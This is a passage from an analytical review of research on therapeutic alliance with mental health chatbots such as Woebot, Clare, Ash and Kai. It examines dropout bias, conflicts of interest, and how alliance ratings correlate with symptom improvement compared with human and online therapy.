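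A newer paper, *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, also uses Munder's outpatients for comparison. It reports average scores of 4.10, 4.10 and 4.04 for a parenting chatbot called Pat after 4, 8 and 12 weeks, compared with about 3.8 for the outpatients. It gives Wysa's score as 3.75, which is the average from the 226 people who came back rather than the 1,205 who first rated it.

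How closely chatbot scores match those from human therapy depends heavily on which human therapy study is used for comparison. Beatty and colleagues list two more studies of people with depression, with average bond scores of 3.6 and 4.1. Wysa's 3.98 falls between them. In the Woebot comparison, the human therapy ratings came after two to eight weeks of therapy, whereas Woebot's users had used it for five days at most. Neither Darcy and colleagues nor Beatty and colleagues tested the differences statistically.

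A fair comparison would require randomly assigning similar people to a chatbot or a therapist and collecting alliance ratings from both groups in the same week. Jacobson told The Star that he hoped future trials would compare Therabot directly with human therapists. The closest comparison so far is a much weaker test, because the control group received an e-book instead of seeing a therapist. In that trial, which Im and Woo describe, users of a CBT chatbot called XiaoE reported a stronger alliance than the e-book group.

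### Who is left to give a rating

People who dislike an app tend to delete it, often before anyone surveys them. Suppose 100 people install a chatbot. Sixty like it and would give it an alliance score of 4.0, and forty don't and would give it 2.5, so the true average is 3.4. If 45 of the people who like it answer the questionnaire but only 10 of the others do, the published average will be 3.7, which is too high even though the answers are honest and the arithmetic is correct.

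Surveys of current users have a similar problem. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that stronger alliance was associated with more frequent use, so a survey that recruits whoever is using a chatbot on a given day will over-represent people who feel connected to it.

Dropout does not always make alliance scores look too high. Clare's users who left had rated it higher in the first few days than those who stayed. The 53 people remaining at week four had given it an average of 3.20 in those first days, and the 21 who lasted until week eight had given it 2.91. For the overall average to be 3.76, the 295 people who had left by week four must have given it about 3.86. The 2025 paper described both those who completed the study and those who left as starting with a strong alliance, but the week-eight group's 2.91 is well below the usual cut-off of 3.45.

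Distress may explain part of this. People who were more depressed and anxious at the start rated their alliance with Clare higher (a correlation of 0.37) and were also more likely to leave. Perhaps those who felt worst had the highest hopes for Clare, and their early ratings reflected those hopes. Woebot users showed no such pattern, with a correlation of −0.04 between depression and the bond.

This kind of dropout can reverse the apparent trend. The average alliance score for Clare fell from 3.76 to 3.40 to 3.34 because the people who had given the highest ratings dropped out. Among the 53, the average rose from 3.20 to 3.40, and among the 21 it rose from 2.91 to 3.34. The rise among the 53 could be chance, since its interval just reaches zero, but there is no sign that the people who stayed grew less attached to Clare.

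First-week ratings are also based on very little contact. Someone could qualify to rate Clare after one introductory call of three to six minutes, which is enough for a first impression but hardly for a working relationship. But scores are also high after longer use. Therabot's users had used it for a month when they rated it, and Pat's scores barely changed over twelve weeks. *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, measured alliance every week on a different scale. Scores were already high in week one and slightly higher in week four, with no difference between the therapies.

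### Who did the research

Everyone who wrote the Woebot paper worked for Woebot Health. The Wysa paper and the first Clare paper also list the chatbot's maker among their authors' affiliations. University researchers developed Therabot, and Dartmouth paid for the trial, but the trial's lead researchers now have a commercial interest in the chatbot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) states that Jacobson and Heinz co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use. Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) credits Jacobson with working to license the technology for the company.

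Darcy and colleagues list their own position among their study's limitations. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect what a paper emphasises than the accuracy of its scores. The Woebot paper's title describes the bond (3.84) as "human-level", though the total score of 3.36 would have missed the paper's 3.45 cut-off for a high bond. The Wysa abstract reports an improvement that the paper's own tests didn't support. Both papers do include the less flattering numbers.

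The numbers themselves are harder to check. Woebot Health kept its data private because they were proprietary. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that Therabot exists only inside approved research studies, so other teams can't download it and repeat the measurement. The second Clare paper is the most independent of the group, since it lists only hospital departments as author affiliations and the company had no access to the research data. It is also the least flattering, although with so few studies that may be a coincidence.

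### The same average with different correlations

An average alliance score of 3.8 could occur with almost any correlation between alliance and improvement, even if none of the problems above existed and everyone who tried a chatbot rated it honestly after a month.

The table shows three invented chatbots, A, B and C, with five users each. The alliance scores are the same for all three. The last three columns show how many points each user's PHQ-9 score fell over the following month, so higher numbers mean more improvement.

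| User | Alliance score | Improvement with A | Improvement with B | Improvement with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| **Average** | **3.8** | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| **Correlation (*r*)** | | **0** | **0.28** | **0.99** |

All three chatbots have an average alliance of 3.8 and an average improvement of 5 points, so they would look identical in a paper that published only averages. But alliance scores don't predict improvement with chatbot A, and they predict it almost perfectly with C. With B, the correlation between alliance and improvement is the same as in face-to-face therapy, though B's data differ from A's only in that users 2 and 4 have swapped results. One swap changes the correlation this much partly because each chatbot has only five users, far too few for a real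 study.

Of the studies above, only the Clare follow-up relates alliance to later symptoms. At week four, Schäfer and colleagues compared the 53 remaining users' alliance scores with their depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety. No correlation was larger than 0.20 in either direction. People who sent more messages tended to report a weaker alliance, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.36.

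The symptom result is only weak evidence against a link between alliance and outcomes because the sample was small. With 53 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the 0.28 found in human therapy. Even a correlation of exactly zero would have an interval extending to 0.27.

The correlations also use the severity of people's symptoms at week four, not how much they had changed. For example, one user might start at 10 on the PHQ-4, fall to 7 and rate their alliance with Clare 4.5, while another starts at 3, stays there and rates it 3.0. The first user would have the stronger alliance and the worse symptoms at week four, despite being the only one to improve. This could easily happen with Clare, because the most distressed people gave it the highest ratings at the start.

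Therabot would be a better test than Clare of whether alliance predicts improvement. Its users' alliance scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1.27 against 0.72. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in three Therabot users would have rated it below 3, compared with one in seven for Clare. Nearly all Therabot users also stayed to the end of the trial. With 100 such users, a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and improvement would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.45, which excludes zero. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health gives the average alliance and the symptom results in its summary of the trial, but does not report the correlation between them.

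## Testing whether alliance goes with symptom improvement

Studies of two other generative chatbots, Ash and Kai, include the correlation between alliance and symptom improvement that is missing from the Therabot results. Ash's users rated the alliance after two weeks, and researchers compared those ratings with their symptoms a month later. The Kai trial was three times as large and had control groups, but its students apparently rated the chatbot only at the end. In both studies, people who gave higher ratings tended to improve more. The correlation for Ash is about as strong as in human therapy. It is probably weaker for Kai, although the trial's abstract makes it look about twice as strong.

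### Ash: alliance at week two, symptoms at week six

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults in the United States who used Ash, a text and voice chatbot, between May and September 2025. Its maker, Slingshot AI, trained the underlying model on data that included more than 100,000 hours of anonymised mental health transcripts. Participants found the study through adverts on Meta and needed a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 to take part. They repeated the questionnaires after two, four, six and ten weeks.

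By week six, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen from 15.5 to 10.8 and the average GAD-7 score from 13.1 to 9.5. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this improvement Ash caused. This matters less for testing whether alliance goes with improvement, because that test compares Ash's users with one another.

The average WAI-SR rating rose from 3.73 at week two to 3.96 at week six, when users rated the bond 4.09, goals 3.97 and tasks 3.81. Users who liked Ash also tended to approve of its goals and exercises. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, which for 12 items implies an average correlation of about 0.67 between items, compared with about 0.45 for CanRelax.

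People who rated the alliance higher at week two had fewer symptoms at week six. Hull and colleagues report that alliance explained 9% of the variance in depression and 11% in anxiety, so the correlations are about 0.30 and 0.33. If all 218 people who completed the week-six questionnaires were in this analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with depression would run from about 0.17 to 0.42. That range includes the correlation of 0.22 that Flückiger and colleagues found for alliance ratings from the first five sessions of human therapy.

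The paper also gives a regression coefficient, β, of −0.16 for the PHQ-9 and −0.15 for the GAD-7, and a reader could easily mistake these for correlations. With a single predictor, β equals the correlation only when both variables are in units of standard deviations. In that case the variance explained would be 0.16², or about 3%, and not the 9% that Hull and colleagues report. The numbers do fit together if β is in ordinary questionnaire points, with the 12 alliance items added up to a total between 12 and 60:

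r ≈ β × SD of alliance ÷ SD of PHQ-9 = −0.16 × 11.0 ÷ 5.99 ≈ −0.29

On this reading, each extra point of total alliance goes with a PHQ-9 score 0.16 points lower. If two users have average ratings of 3.2 and 4.2 at week two, their totals differ by 12 points, so we would expect the second user to score about 1.9 points lower on the PHQ-9 at week six.

That difference is noticeable between groups of people but doesn't help much in predicting one person's score. A guess of 10.8 for every user at week six would typically be off by 6.0 points, and taking each user's alliance rating into account would reduce that error to 5.7.

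Hull and colleagues write that alliance predicted "improvement" at week six, which could mean the change since the start or a lower final score. If it means the final score, differences in how depressed people were at the start might explain some of the link, but probably not much, because people who improved and people who didn't started with similar symptoms.

### Ash users who did not improve

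Hull and colleagues also grouped users by how their depression, anxiety, social support and everyday activity changed from the first day to week ten. They used a growth mixture model, a statistical method for finding groups of people whose scores follow similar curves over time and assigning each person to the most likely group.

| Group | People | Average alliance, week 2 | Average alliance, week 6 |
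|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid improving | 29 (10%) | 4.42 | 4.60 |
| Improving | 129 (42%) | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Non-responders | 147 (48%) | 3.53 | 3.74 |

The small group of rapid improvers gave noticeably higher alliance ratings, but the ratings of the improving group and the non-responders overlap heavily. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen member of the improving group would have rated the alliance higher than a randomly chosen non-responder about 58% of the time. A randomly chosen rapid improver would have done so about 78% of the time.

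Nearly half of the participants were non-responders, yet their average alliance score was still above the 3.45 cut-off for a high alliance. By week six it had reached 3.74, higher than the average for everyone in the Therabot trial. So although alliance correlates with improvement among Ash's users, a high rating is poor evidence that the person who gave it is getting better.

The curves also begin before anyone rated the alliance, so some of the rapid improvers may have rated their alliance with Ash higher at week two because they already felt much better.

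The sample also limits the result. Participants had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, which excluded anyone who gave up within days, and 87 of the 305 did not complete the week-six questionnaire. Hull and colleagues found no sign that people with worse symptoms were more likely to skip questionnaires, but people who disliked Ash may have been.

Slingshot AI employs two of the four authors and helped to fund another's research, and the fourth holds advisor shares in the company. They have put their analysis code online and offer the questionnaire data on request, so other researchers could check the correlations. Woebot Health allowed less outside checking.

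### The Kai trial

In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to one of three groups for 12 weeks. The first group, of 336 students, got access to Kai, a chatbot inside WhatsApp or iMessage that combines open conversation with structured exercises, mood check-ins and a journal. The researchers encouraged them to use it at least three times a week. Another 331 students attended weekly group therapy with a psychologist, and 328 went on a waiting list.

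After 12 weeks, anxiety scores (GAD-7) in the Kai group were 2.17 points lower than in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list. Depression scores (PHQ-9) were 1.99 points lower than on the waiting list but not reliably different from those in group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. Three months later, anxiety scores in the Kai group were still 1.65 points lower than in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

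These are differences between groups, and the underlying scores are less impressive. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, report average scores for 977 students. The students appear to be from the same trial, since the two papers have the same design and nearly identical results.

| Group | GAD-7 before | GAD-7 after | Change | PHQ-9 before | PHQ-9 after | Change |
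|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 | 7.64 | 6.72 | −0.92 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 | 8.15 | 7.88 | −0.27 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 | 7.91 | 8.90 | +0.99 |

Students who used Kai improved by less than a point on each questionnaire, and more than half of Kai's advantage over the waiting list came from the waiting-list students getting worse. That advantage can still be a real benefit, because Kai may have protected students from a rise in anxiety that would otherwise have happened. Shoshani said in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* that the trial took place during a long period of stress and uncertainty in Israel, and random assignment makes it likely that all three groups lived through similar events. But the Kai group changed so little on average that students who "improved more"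 than others will often have only worsened less.

### How a structural equation model works

To study alliance, Shoshani and colleagues compared students within the Kai group, much as Hull and colleagues compared Ash's users.

They measured alliance with 15 items from a questionnaire about counsellors, covering warmth, empathy and professionalism. None of those headings corresponds to agreement on goals or tasks, so the score is closer to the bond than to the whole alliance. They then fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions that a computer estimates together:

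1. The researchers draw a diagram with an arrow for each influence they have in mind. For Kai, one arrow ran from alliance to engagement and another from engagement to symptom improvement.
2. They choose measures for each part of the diagram. If several questionnaires cover the same thing, the computer can estimate what they have in common, known as a latent variable. This removes some of the noise in each questionnaire.
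3. The computer estimates a path coefficient, β, for each arrow, usually in standard deviations. If β is 0.31, people who are one standard deviation higher on the first variable are on average 0.31 standard deviations higher on the second, with any other arrows into it held constant.
4. Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives the indirect effect, and adding the coefficient of any direct arrow gives the total effect.
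5. The researchers check how closely the correlations implied by the diagram match those in the data.

Shoshani and colleagues' companion paper contains a worked example. It combines loneliness, low social support and insecure attachment into a latent variable. The path from this variable to the number of messages a student sent was 0.41, and the path from messages to the change in anxiety was −0.44, where a minus sign means that anxiety fell. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.18. The direct path added only −0.02, for a sum of −0.20, close to the paper's reported total of −0.22. Because the indirect effect made up almost all of the association, the researchers call the result "full mediation", but they warn that they had not planned this analysis in advance.

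Mediation is a claim about causes, however, and the calculation uses only correlations. In a simple chain of three variables, reversing the direction of every effect gives a model that fits the data equally well. Lonely students may have sent more messages and become less anxious as a result, or students who were becoming less anxious may have found it easier to keep writing. Only the timing of the measurements, or an experiment, can help distinguish these explanations.

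### Which path the −0.58 belongs to

The abstract of the Kai trial reports path coefficients of 0.31 between alliance and engagement and −0.58 between alliance and symptom improvement. If the −0.58 were a simple correlation, alliance would explain about a third of the variation in improvement, four times as much as it does in face-to-face therapy.

The −0.58 almost certainly describes the path from engagement to improvement. ReachMD attributes it to that path and also reports an indirect effect of −0.18 from alliance through engagement to improvement (95% interval −0.27 to −0.10), which is not in the abstract. Multiplying 0.31 by −0.58 gives the same figure when rounded. Shoshani also told HCPLive that alliance predicted engagement and engagement predicted improvement.

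An effect of 0.18 is modest. Students whose ratings were one standard deviation above average saw their symptoms improve by an extra 0.18 standard deviations, which would be about 0.8 points on the GAD-7. If engagement means the number of messages, these students also sent about 46 more than the typical 221.

The −0.18 covers only the effect of alliance through engagement. Alliance might also help in ways unrelated to the number of messages, for example if a student who trusts Kai does a breathing exercise properly instead of just reading about it. The total effect would then be larger. Without such a direct effect, the model implies a correlation of 0.18 between alliance and improvement, or about 3% of the variance.

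The engagement path may be large partly because the model uses latent variables. In a companion paper, Shoshani and colleagues used ordinary regression, controlled for students' initial symptoms, and found coefficients for messages of −0.39 for anxiety and −0.27 for depression.

### When the students rated Kai

The timing of the measurements undermines the claim that alliance led students to send more messages. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists ratings of Kai only at three months, when the final symptom questionnaires were also due. By then the students had already sent the messages that their alliance was supposed to encourage. Feeling supported may have led them to write more, but writing more may equally have made them feel supported.

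Asking about alliance and improvement at the same time can also inflate the correlation, since a student answering on a good day may rate both Kai and the past month more favorably. If this happened in the Kai study, the true correlation would be smaller than 0.18.

At least the researchers seem to have proposed the chain before the results were in. The ISRCTN entry lists it among the trial's hypotheses, with alliance predicting engagement and engagement in turn mediating improvement. The trial was registered on 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began, according to the companion paper, but well before any student could have finished 12 weeks.

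Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that students found Kai as warm and professional as students in the therapy groups found their human therapists. Yet anxiety fell slightly among students who used Kai and rose among those in the therapy groups. Greater perceived warmth is unlikely to explain Kai's better results for anxiety, though students may mean different things when they call a chatbot warm and when they call a psychologist warm.

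### Alliance, use and improvement with other chatbots

The chain from alliance to engagement to improvement sounds natural, but neither half of it holds consistently elsewhere.

Some evidence supports the first half. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports a correlation of 0.26 between alliance and frequency of use, which is similar to the path of 0.31, though that survey also measured both at the same time. Schäfer and colleagues found that the relationship was in the opposite direction with Clare.

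Across all Ash users, each extra day of use in a two-week period went with a further fall of 0.15 points in depression scores on the PHQ-9. None of the three measures of use (days, minutes and words) was reliably related to changes in anxiety. With Kai, however, the number of messages predicted anxiety better than it predicted depression.

Among Ash's non-responders, each extra day of use went with a 0.22-point worsening in depression. In the improving group, each extra day went with an improvement of about 0.14 points. The article's main text gives −0.365 for the improving group, but that is the difference between the two groups' slopes. These figures need caution because Hull and colleagues grouped people by how their symptoms changed, then looked for links with symptom change within those groups.

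People may write to a chatbot more often because it is helping or because they are having a bad couple of weeks. If a study includes many people of each kind, the two effects will partly cancel out, and researchers will learn little from average use about who is recovering.

### Criticisms of the Kai trial

Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was unclear from the numerical improvement whether students felt less depressed or anxious. The size of the changes supports this doubt, since a one-point fall on the GAD-7 can come from a single answer changing from "more than half the days" to "several days".

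Other figures from the trial are harder to dismiss. Among students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 52 of 92 in the Kai group finished below 10, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy and 8 of 110 on the waiting list. These differences would matter to students. But the waiting-list figure is strangely low. Some people selected for a high score usually drop back below the threshold without help, as 25 of the 46 students with high post-traumatic stress scores did on the same waiting list.

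The failure of group therapy to reduce anxiety also looks odd. The format may explain it better than attendance, which was good. Shoshani and colleagues' companion paper reports that students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, and 72% went to at least ten. But about 20 students shared each 90-minute session, which left little time for any one person's worries, whereas Kai was available at any hour and adapted its exercises to the individual. Kai's advantage over this programme is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with individual therapy. Shoshani and colleagues make a similar point about the differences in dose and personalisation.

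Human staff also supported the students using Kai. A press release on EurekAlert! describes a support team available around the clock, and according to the companion paper, licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that the software had flagged as risky and could contact the student. This is good practice, but it makes the alliance scores harder to interpret. A student who heard from a clinician, or who knew that someone might be monitoring the conversations, could have rated Kai as caring partly because of the people involved.

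Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* lists two further limitations. Students reported all their own symptoms, without a clinician's assessment, and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up. The dropout affects the later comparisons more than the alliance analysis. Self-report affects the alliance analysis directly, because each student rated both the alliance and their own symptoms, and students knew whether they were using a chatbot.

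Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai and a professor at Reichman University, where the trial took place. However, a research assistant with no ties to the company handled the random assignment, and the data analysts did not know which group each student was in.

### Studies that report alliance as an average

Other researchers have collected alliance ratings and symptom scores from the same people but have mostly published only average alliance ratings. In the 2022 trial of XiaoE, chatbot users reported a stronger alliance than e-book users, but the trial did not test whether the chatbot users with the strongest alliance also improved most. Users of Socrates 2.0, a generative tool from 2025 that helps people question their negative beliefs, rated their bond with it as moderately strong, but those ratings were not compared with outcomes either.

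*A Therapeutic Conversational Agent (Solace) for Management of Chronic Pain* reports that 175 Solace users averaged 188 on the full 36-item Working Alliance Inventory, or 5.2 per item on its scale from 1 to 7. Users rated goals highest, at 5.7, and the bond lowest, at 4.9, the reverse of the usual order for chatbots. Perhaps people in chronic pain have an unusually clear idea of what they want from a program.

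*Anna vs. Judith* may have the most promising unused data, because its participants rated both alliance and social anxiety every week for four weeks. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether a person's alliance rises before or after their anxiety falls.

These gaps could bias the overall picture, because a team that finds a correlation has a reason to put it in the abstract, while a team that finds nothing may leave the analysis out. Another concern is that both positive results come from groups with ties to the chatbot's maker, while the mostly null result, for Clare, comes from researchers who kept their data away from the company. The Clare sample was so small that chance could explain the difference. Schläpfer and colleagues' CanRelax trial also tests the link and can separate the bond from tasks and goals.

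### The results on one scale

The table below uses Kai's −0.18 in place of a correlation, which is legitimate only if alliance has no direct effect on improvement. The −0.58 is not comparable with any other study's alliance results. For Clare, the table shows the range within which all the correlations with week-four severity fell. As before, a positive *r* is favourable.

Only the Ash users rated the alliance long before the outcome was measured, so their figures are the most useful for predicting improvement.

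| Treatment | When people rated the alliance | Outcome | People | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face therapy | at various points | various, mostly symptoms | about 30,000 | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Ash, depression | week 2 | PHQ-9 at week 6 | up to 218 | 0.30 | about 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Ash, anxiety | week 2 | GAD-7 at week 6 | up to 218 | 0.33 | about 0.21 to 0.44 |
| Kai, through engagement only | week 12 | symptom improvement by week 12 | up to 336 | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.27 |
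| Clare | week 4 | symptoms and loneliness at week 4 | 53 | −0.20 to 0.20 | about −0.45 to 0.45 |

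## Separating the bond from agreement on tasks and goals

The Ash results relate symptoms to the total alliance score, so they can't distinguish users who were fond of the chatbot from users who thought its exercises were right for them. In online programmes, agreement on tasks has predicted outcomes about twice as well as the bond. Chatbot users often rate the bond highest, but if chatbots follow the same pattern as online programmes, the bond is the part of the alliance that predicts recovery least well.

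### CanRelax

CanRelax is a relaxation and mindfulness app for adults with cancer. Its rule-based chatbot, Lumy, coaches users once a week. Users choose from seven exercises and decide every two weeks how many they want to do. The designers worked hard to build a bond with users, so Lumy uses their nicknames, celebrates their achievements and adapts each session to the previous ones.

The original trial randomly assigned adults with high distress to the app or a waiting list, and gave the app to another group with low distress. Schläpfer and colleagues pooled all three groups, since people on the waiting list also received the app after ten weeks. Users rated the alliance four weeks after starting the app and their distress at ten weeks. The distress scale runs from 0 to 45 and combines the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questions, except the one on suicidal thoughts. Average distress fell from 16.2 to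 11.9.

Only 117 of 277 people had complete enough data for the analysis. Their average age was 56, 84% were women, and breast cancer was the most common diagnosis. The other 160 looked similar at the start, but they may have felt differently about the app. Schläpfer and colleagues suspect that losing dissatisfied users made the correlation look weaker than it was. That is plausible, though with Clare the more enthusiastic users left.

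The partial correlations below estimate how alliance is related to later distress among people with the same initial distress, sex, age and expectations of the app. The paper reports −0.18 for the total alliance score, but the table reverses the sign so that, as before, positive numbers are favourable.

| Part of the alliance | Average at week 4 | Correlation with lower distress at week 10 | 95% interval |
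|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.37 |
| Goals | 3.46 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.37 |
| Bond | 4.04 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.27 |
| Total | 3.43 | 0.18 | 0.00 to 0.35 |

The bond had the highest average rating but the weakest correlation. The exercises had the strongest correlation, although users rated them below the middle of the scale. Schläpfer and colleagues had planned to test only the total score, and they describe the results for the separate parts as exploratory. They also analysed men and women separately, but with only 19 men, the results for men are too imprecise to be useful.

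People who expected more from CanRelax reported a stronger alliance. But when Schläpfer and colleagues added expectations, age and sex to an analysis that already adjusted for initial distress, the correlation between the total alliance score and outcome rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.18. Initial expectations therefore don't seem to explain the correlation.

### What a correlation of 0.18 amounts to

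Differences in alliance are associated with 3.2% of the remaining variation in distress (the square of the 0.18 correlation). The paper reports about 5%, but that would require a correlation of 0.22. The interval runs from 0% to 12%, so the discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty.

To convert the correlation into points on the distress scale, we need to know how much people still differed after the adjustments. The standard deviation at week 10 was 6.9 points. If the adjustments had removed none of it, a user whose alliance was one standard deviation above average (0.71 points on the scale from 1 to 5) would have scored 0.18 × 6.9, or 1.2 points lower. They probably removed some. If initial distress had a correlation of 0.5 with later distress, for example, and the other adjustments added nothing, the remaining standard deviation would be

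6.9 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 6.0

and the difference would be 1.1 points. The corresponding difference for the bond would be 0.6 points.

So a clearly stronger alliance went with about one point less distress, on a scale where the average user improved by 4.3 points. This is nearly useless for predicting one person's distress, since on the same assumptions, knowing their alliance rating would reduce the typical error from 6.0 points to 5.9.

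### Selfapy

The Selfapy study provides a comparison that doesn't involve a chatbot. Haaf and colleagues analysed data from 301 adults, half of whom used the guided version of Selfapy and received an average of eight calls, about 22 minutes each, from a trainee psychotherapist. The others used the unguided version, which had only a chat function for technical questions. Both groups rated the alliance after 6 and 12 weeks.

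The table shows how those ratings correlated with improvement in depression since the start, after adjustment for how depressed people were to begin with.

| Version | Alliance rated | Improvement by | Tasks | Goals | Bond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With calls | week 6 | week 12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Without calls | week 6 | week 12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| With calls | week 12 | week 12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
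| Without calls | week 12 | week 12 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| With calls | week 12 | week 24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Without calls | week 12 | week 24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In the group without calls, the correlation of 0.15 between the total alliance score and improvement by week 12 was not reliably different from zero. Only agreement on tasks correlated reliably with improvement. Agreement on tasks also had the strongest correlation in that group at week 24, but by then 58% of participants had stopped answering the questionnaires, and Haaf and colleagues had to estimate the missing scores statistically.

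None of the week-6 correlations was reliable. Among people who received calls, alliance had no relationship with improvement when they rated it halfway through and a moderate one when they rated it at the end. Among those who worked alone, the total correlation was weak at both points (0.12 and then 0.15). Neither result supports using an early rating to predict improvement.

The questionnaire's wording probably made the bond look like a weaker predictor of improvement in the group without calls. Everyone answered the same items, including "My therapist and I respect each other", although half had no therapist. Haaf and colleagues had asked them to rate the programme as a whole, but some may have guessed. Random guesses would make any true correlation between the bond and improvement appear smaller.

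### Whether tasks really predict better than the bond

The intervals from CanRelax don't show whether agreement on tasks predicts outcomes better than the bond does. Only the interval for tasks excludes zero (0.01 to 0.37, compared with −0.09 to 0.27 for the bond), but the two overlap for most of their length. The overlap doesn't establish that they predict equally well, so the difference itself needs a test that accounts for the same people having rated both.

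The published figures allow a rough calculation. The standard deviation of the total was 0.71. It would have been 0.47 if ratings of tasks, goals and the bond had been unrelated, which implies an average correlation of about 0.64 between the three parts. Using that value, the difference of 0.10 between tasks and the bond has a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.26, so the CanRelax results are compatible with no difference. A study would need around 550 users, nearly five times as many as CanRelax had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10.

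*The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome* compared the two directly, using ratings from 223 patients in Deprexis, an online depression programme with weekly email support from a clinician or trainee. It entered both ratings into one statistical model, so each coefficient holds the other rating constant. Nine months after treatment, patients who had rated agreement on tasks and goals one point higher scored 1.74 points lower on the PHQ-9. Those who had rated the bond one point higher scored 0.57 points higher, which may be due to chance. In this sample, agreement on tasks and goals predicted outcomes better than the bond did. The difference between the two coefficients is more than three times its standard error, even under the least favourable assumption about how the estimates are related.

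However, Deprexis patients rated the alliance only when treatment ended. The model's coefficients imply that patients who rated tasks and goals one point higher were already about two points less depressed by then. Their ratings did not predict further improvement. The bond items were also about the person who sent the emails, and the average patient wrote to that person only twice.

In both meta-analyses of online programmes, agreement on tasks also predicted outcomes better than the bond did, although Probst and colleagues called tasks only "slightly more predictive". Outside trials, *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) found that Reddit users' opinions of AI support were far more closely associated with task agreement than with the bond.

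These results make it likely that agreement on tasks predicts outcomes better than the bond does in online programmes, particularly those with a human helper. The same may well be true of chatbots, but CanRelax was too small to settle the question. The Kai trial is a reason for caution, since answers to its bond-like questions were still linked to improvement, through engagement.

### Why the bond might predict less

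Schläpfer and colleagues suggest that the bond correlation in CanRelax may be low because so many users gave Lumy top marks. Such a ceiling does weaken correlations, but it can't plausibly halve this one by itself. If users' true bonds followed a bell curve, distress were steadily lower among users with stronger bonds, and everyone in the top quarter scored 5, the correlation would shrink by only about 5%. With 40% of users at the top, it would shrink by about 10%, so a true correlation of 0.20 would be measured as 0.18.

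The Selfapy results also support this. Participants who had no calls rated the bond 3.30 on average at week 12, well below the maximum, yet the bond still predicted outcomes less well than agreement on tasks did.

Schläpfer and colleagues also raise the possibility that the bond results from feeling better. A CanRelax user who slept well for the first time in months might credit Lumy and warm to it. The researchers did not measure distress at week 4, so they can't rule this out. But reverse causation would tend to strengthen the bond's correlation with outcomes, because people who had improved by week 4 would give Lumy high ratings and would probably still be less distressed at week 10. It therefore doesn't explain well why the correlation is low, although it is a good reason to distrust whatever correlation there is.

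Reverse causation is at least as much of a problem for task ratings as for bond ratings. Someone who sleeps better after a breathing exercise has good reason to rate it as the right exercise. Among Selfapy users with calls, the correlation between task agreement and improvement rose from 0.00 at week 6 to 0.29 at week 12, a larger rise than for the bond. Measuring alliance and symptoms several times in the same people would help establish which changes first.

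A more promising explanation is that task agreement indicates that the method suits the person. Relaxation exercises may help someone kept awake by tension but do little for someone worried about money, even if both like the chatbot equally.

On most measures, task ratings were no more closely related to programme use than bond ratings were. Among Selfapy users without calls, the number of completed modules correlated at 0.22 with tasks and 0.25 with the bond. For Deprexis, the figures were 0.15 and 0.22. Only finishing Selfapy's core course without calls was linked mainly to tasks. Yet the bond was less closely related to improvement than tasks were. This suggests that a good fit between people and exercises doesn't help mainly by making people practise more. Perhaps the benefit depends on what a person gets out of each exercise as well as on how many they do.

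Task scores might be more strongly associated with outcomes than bond scores partly because some task items already measure benefit. For example, Haaf and colleagues used the item "What I do in therapy opens up new perspectives on my problem." A person who agrees with it is reporting a benefit, and would be expected to have lower symptoms too. Bond items about respect or appreciation overlap much less with the outcome.

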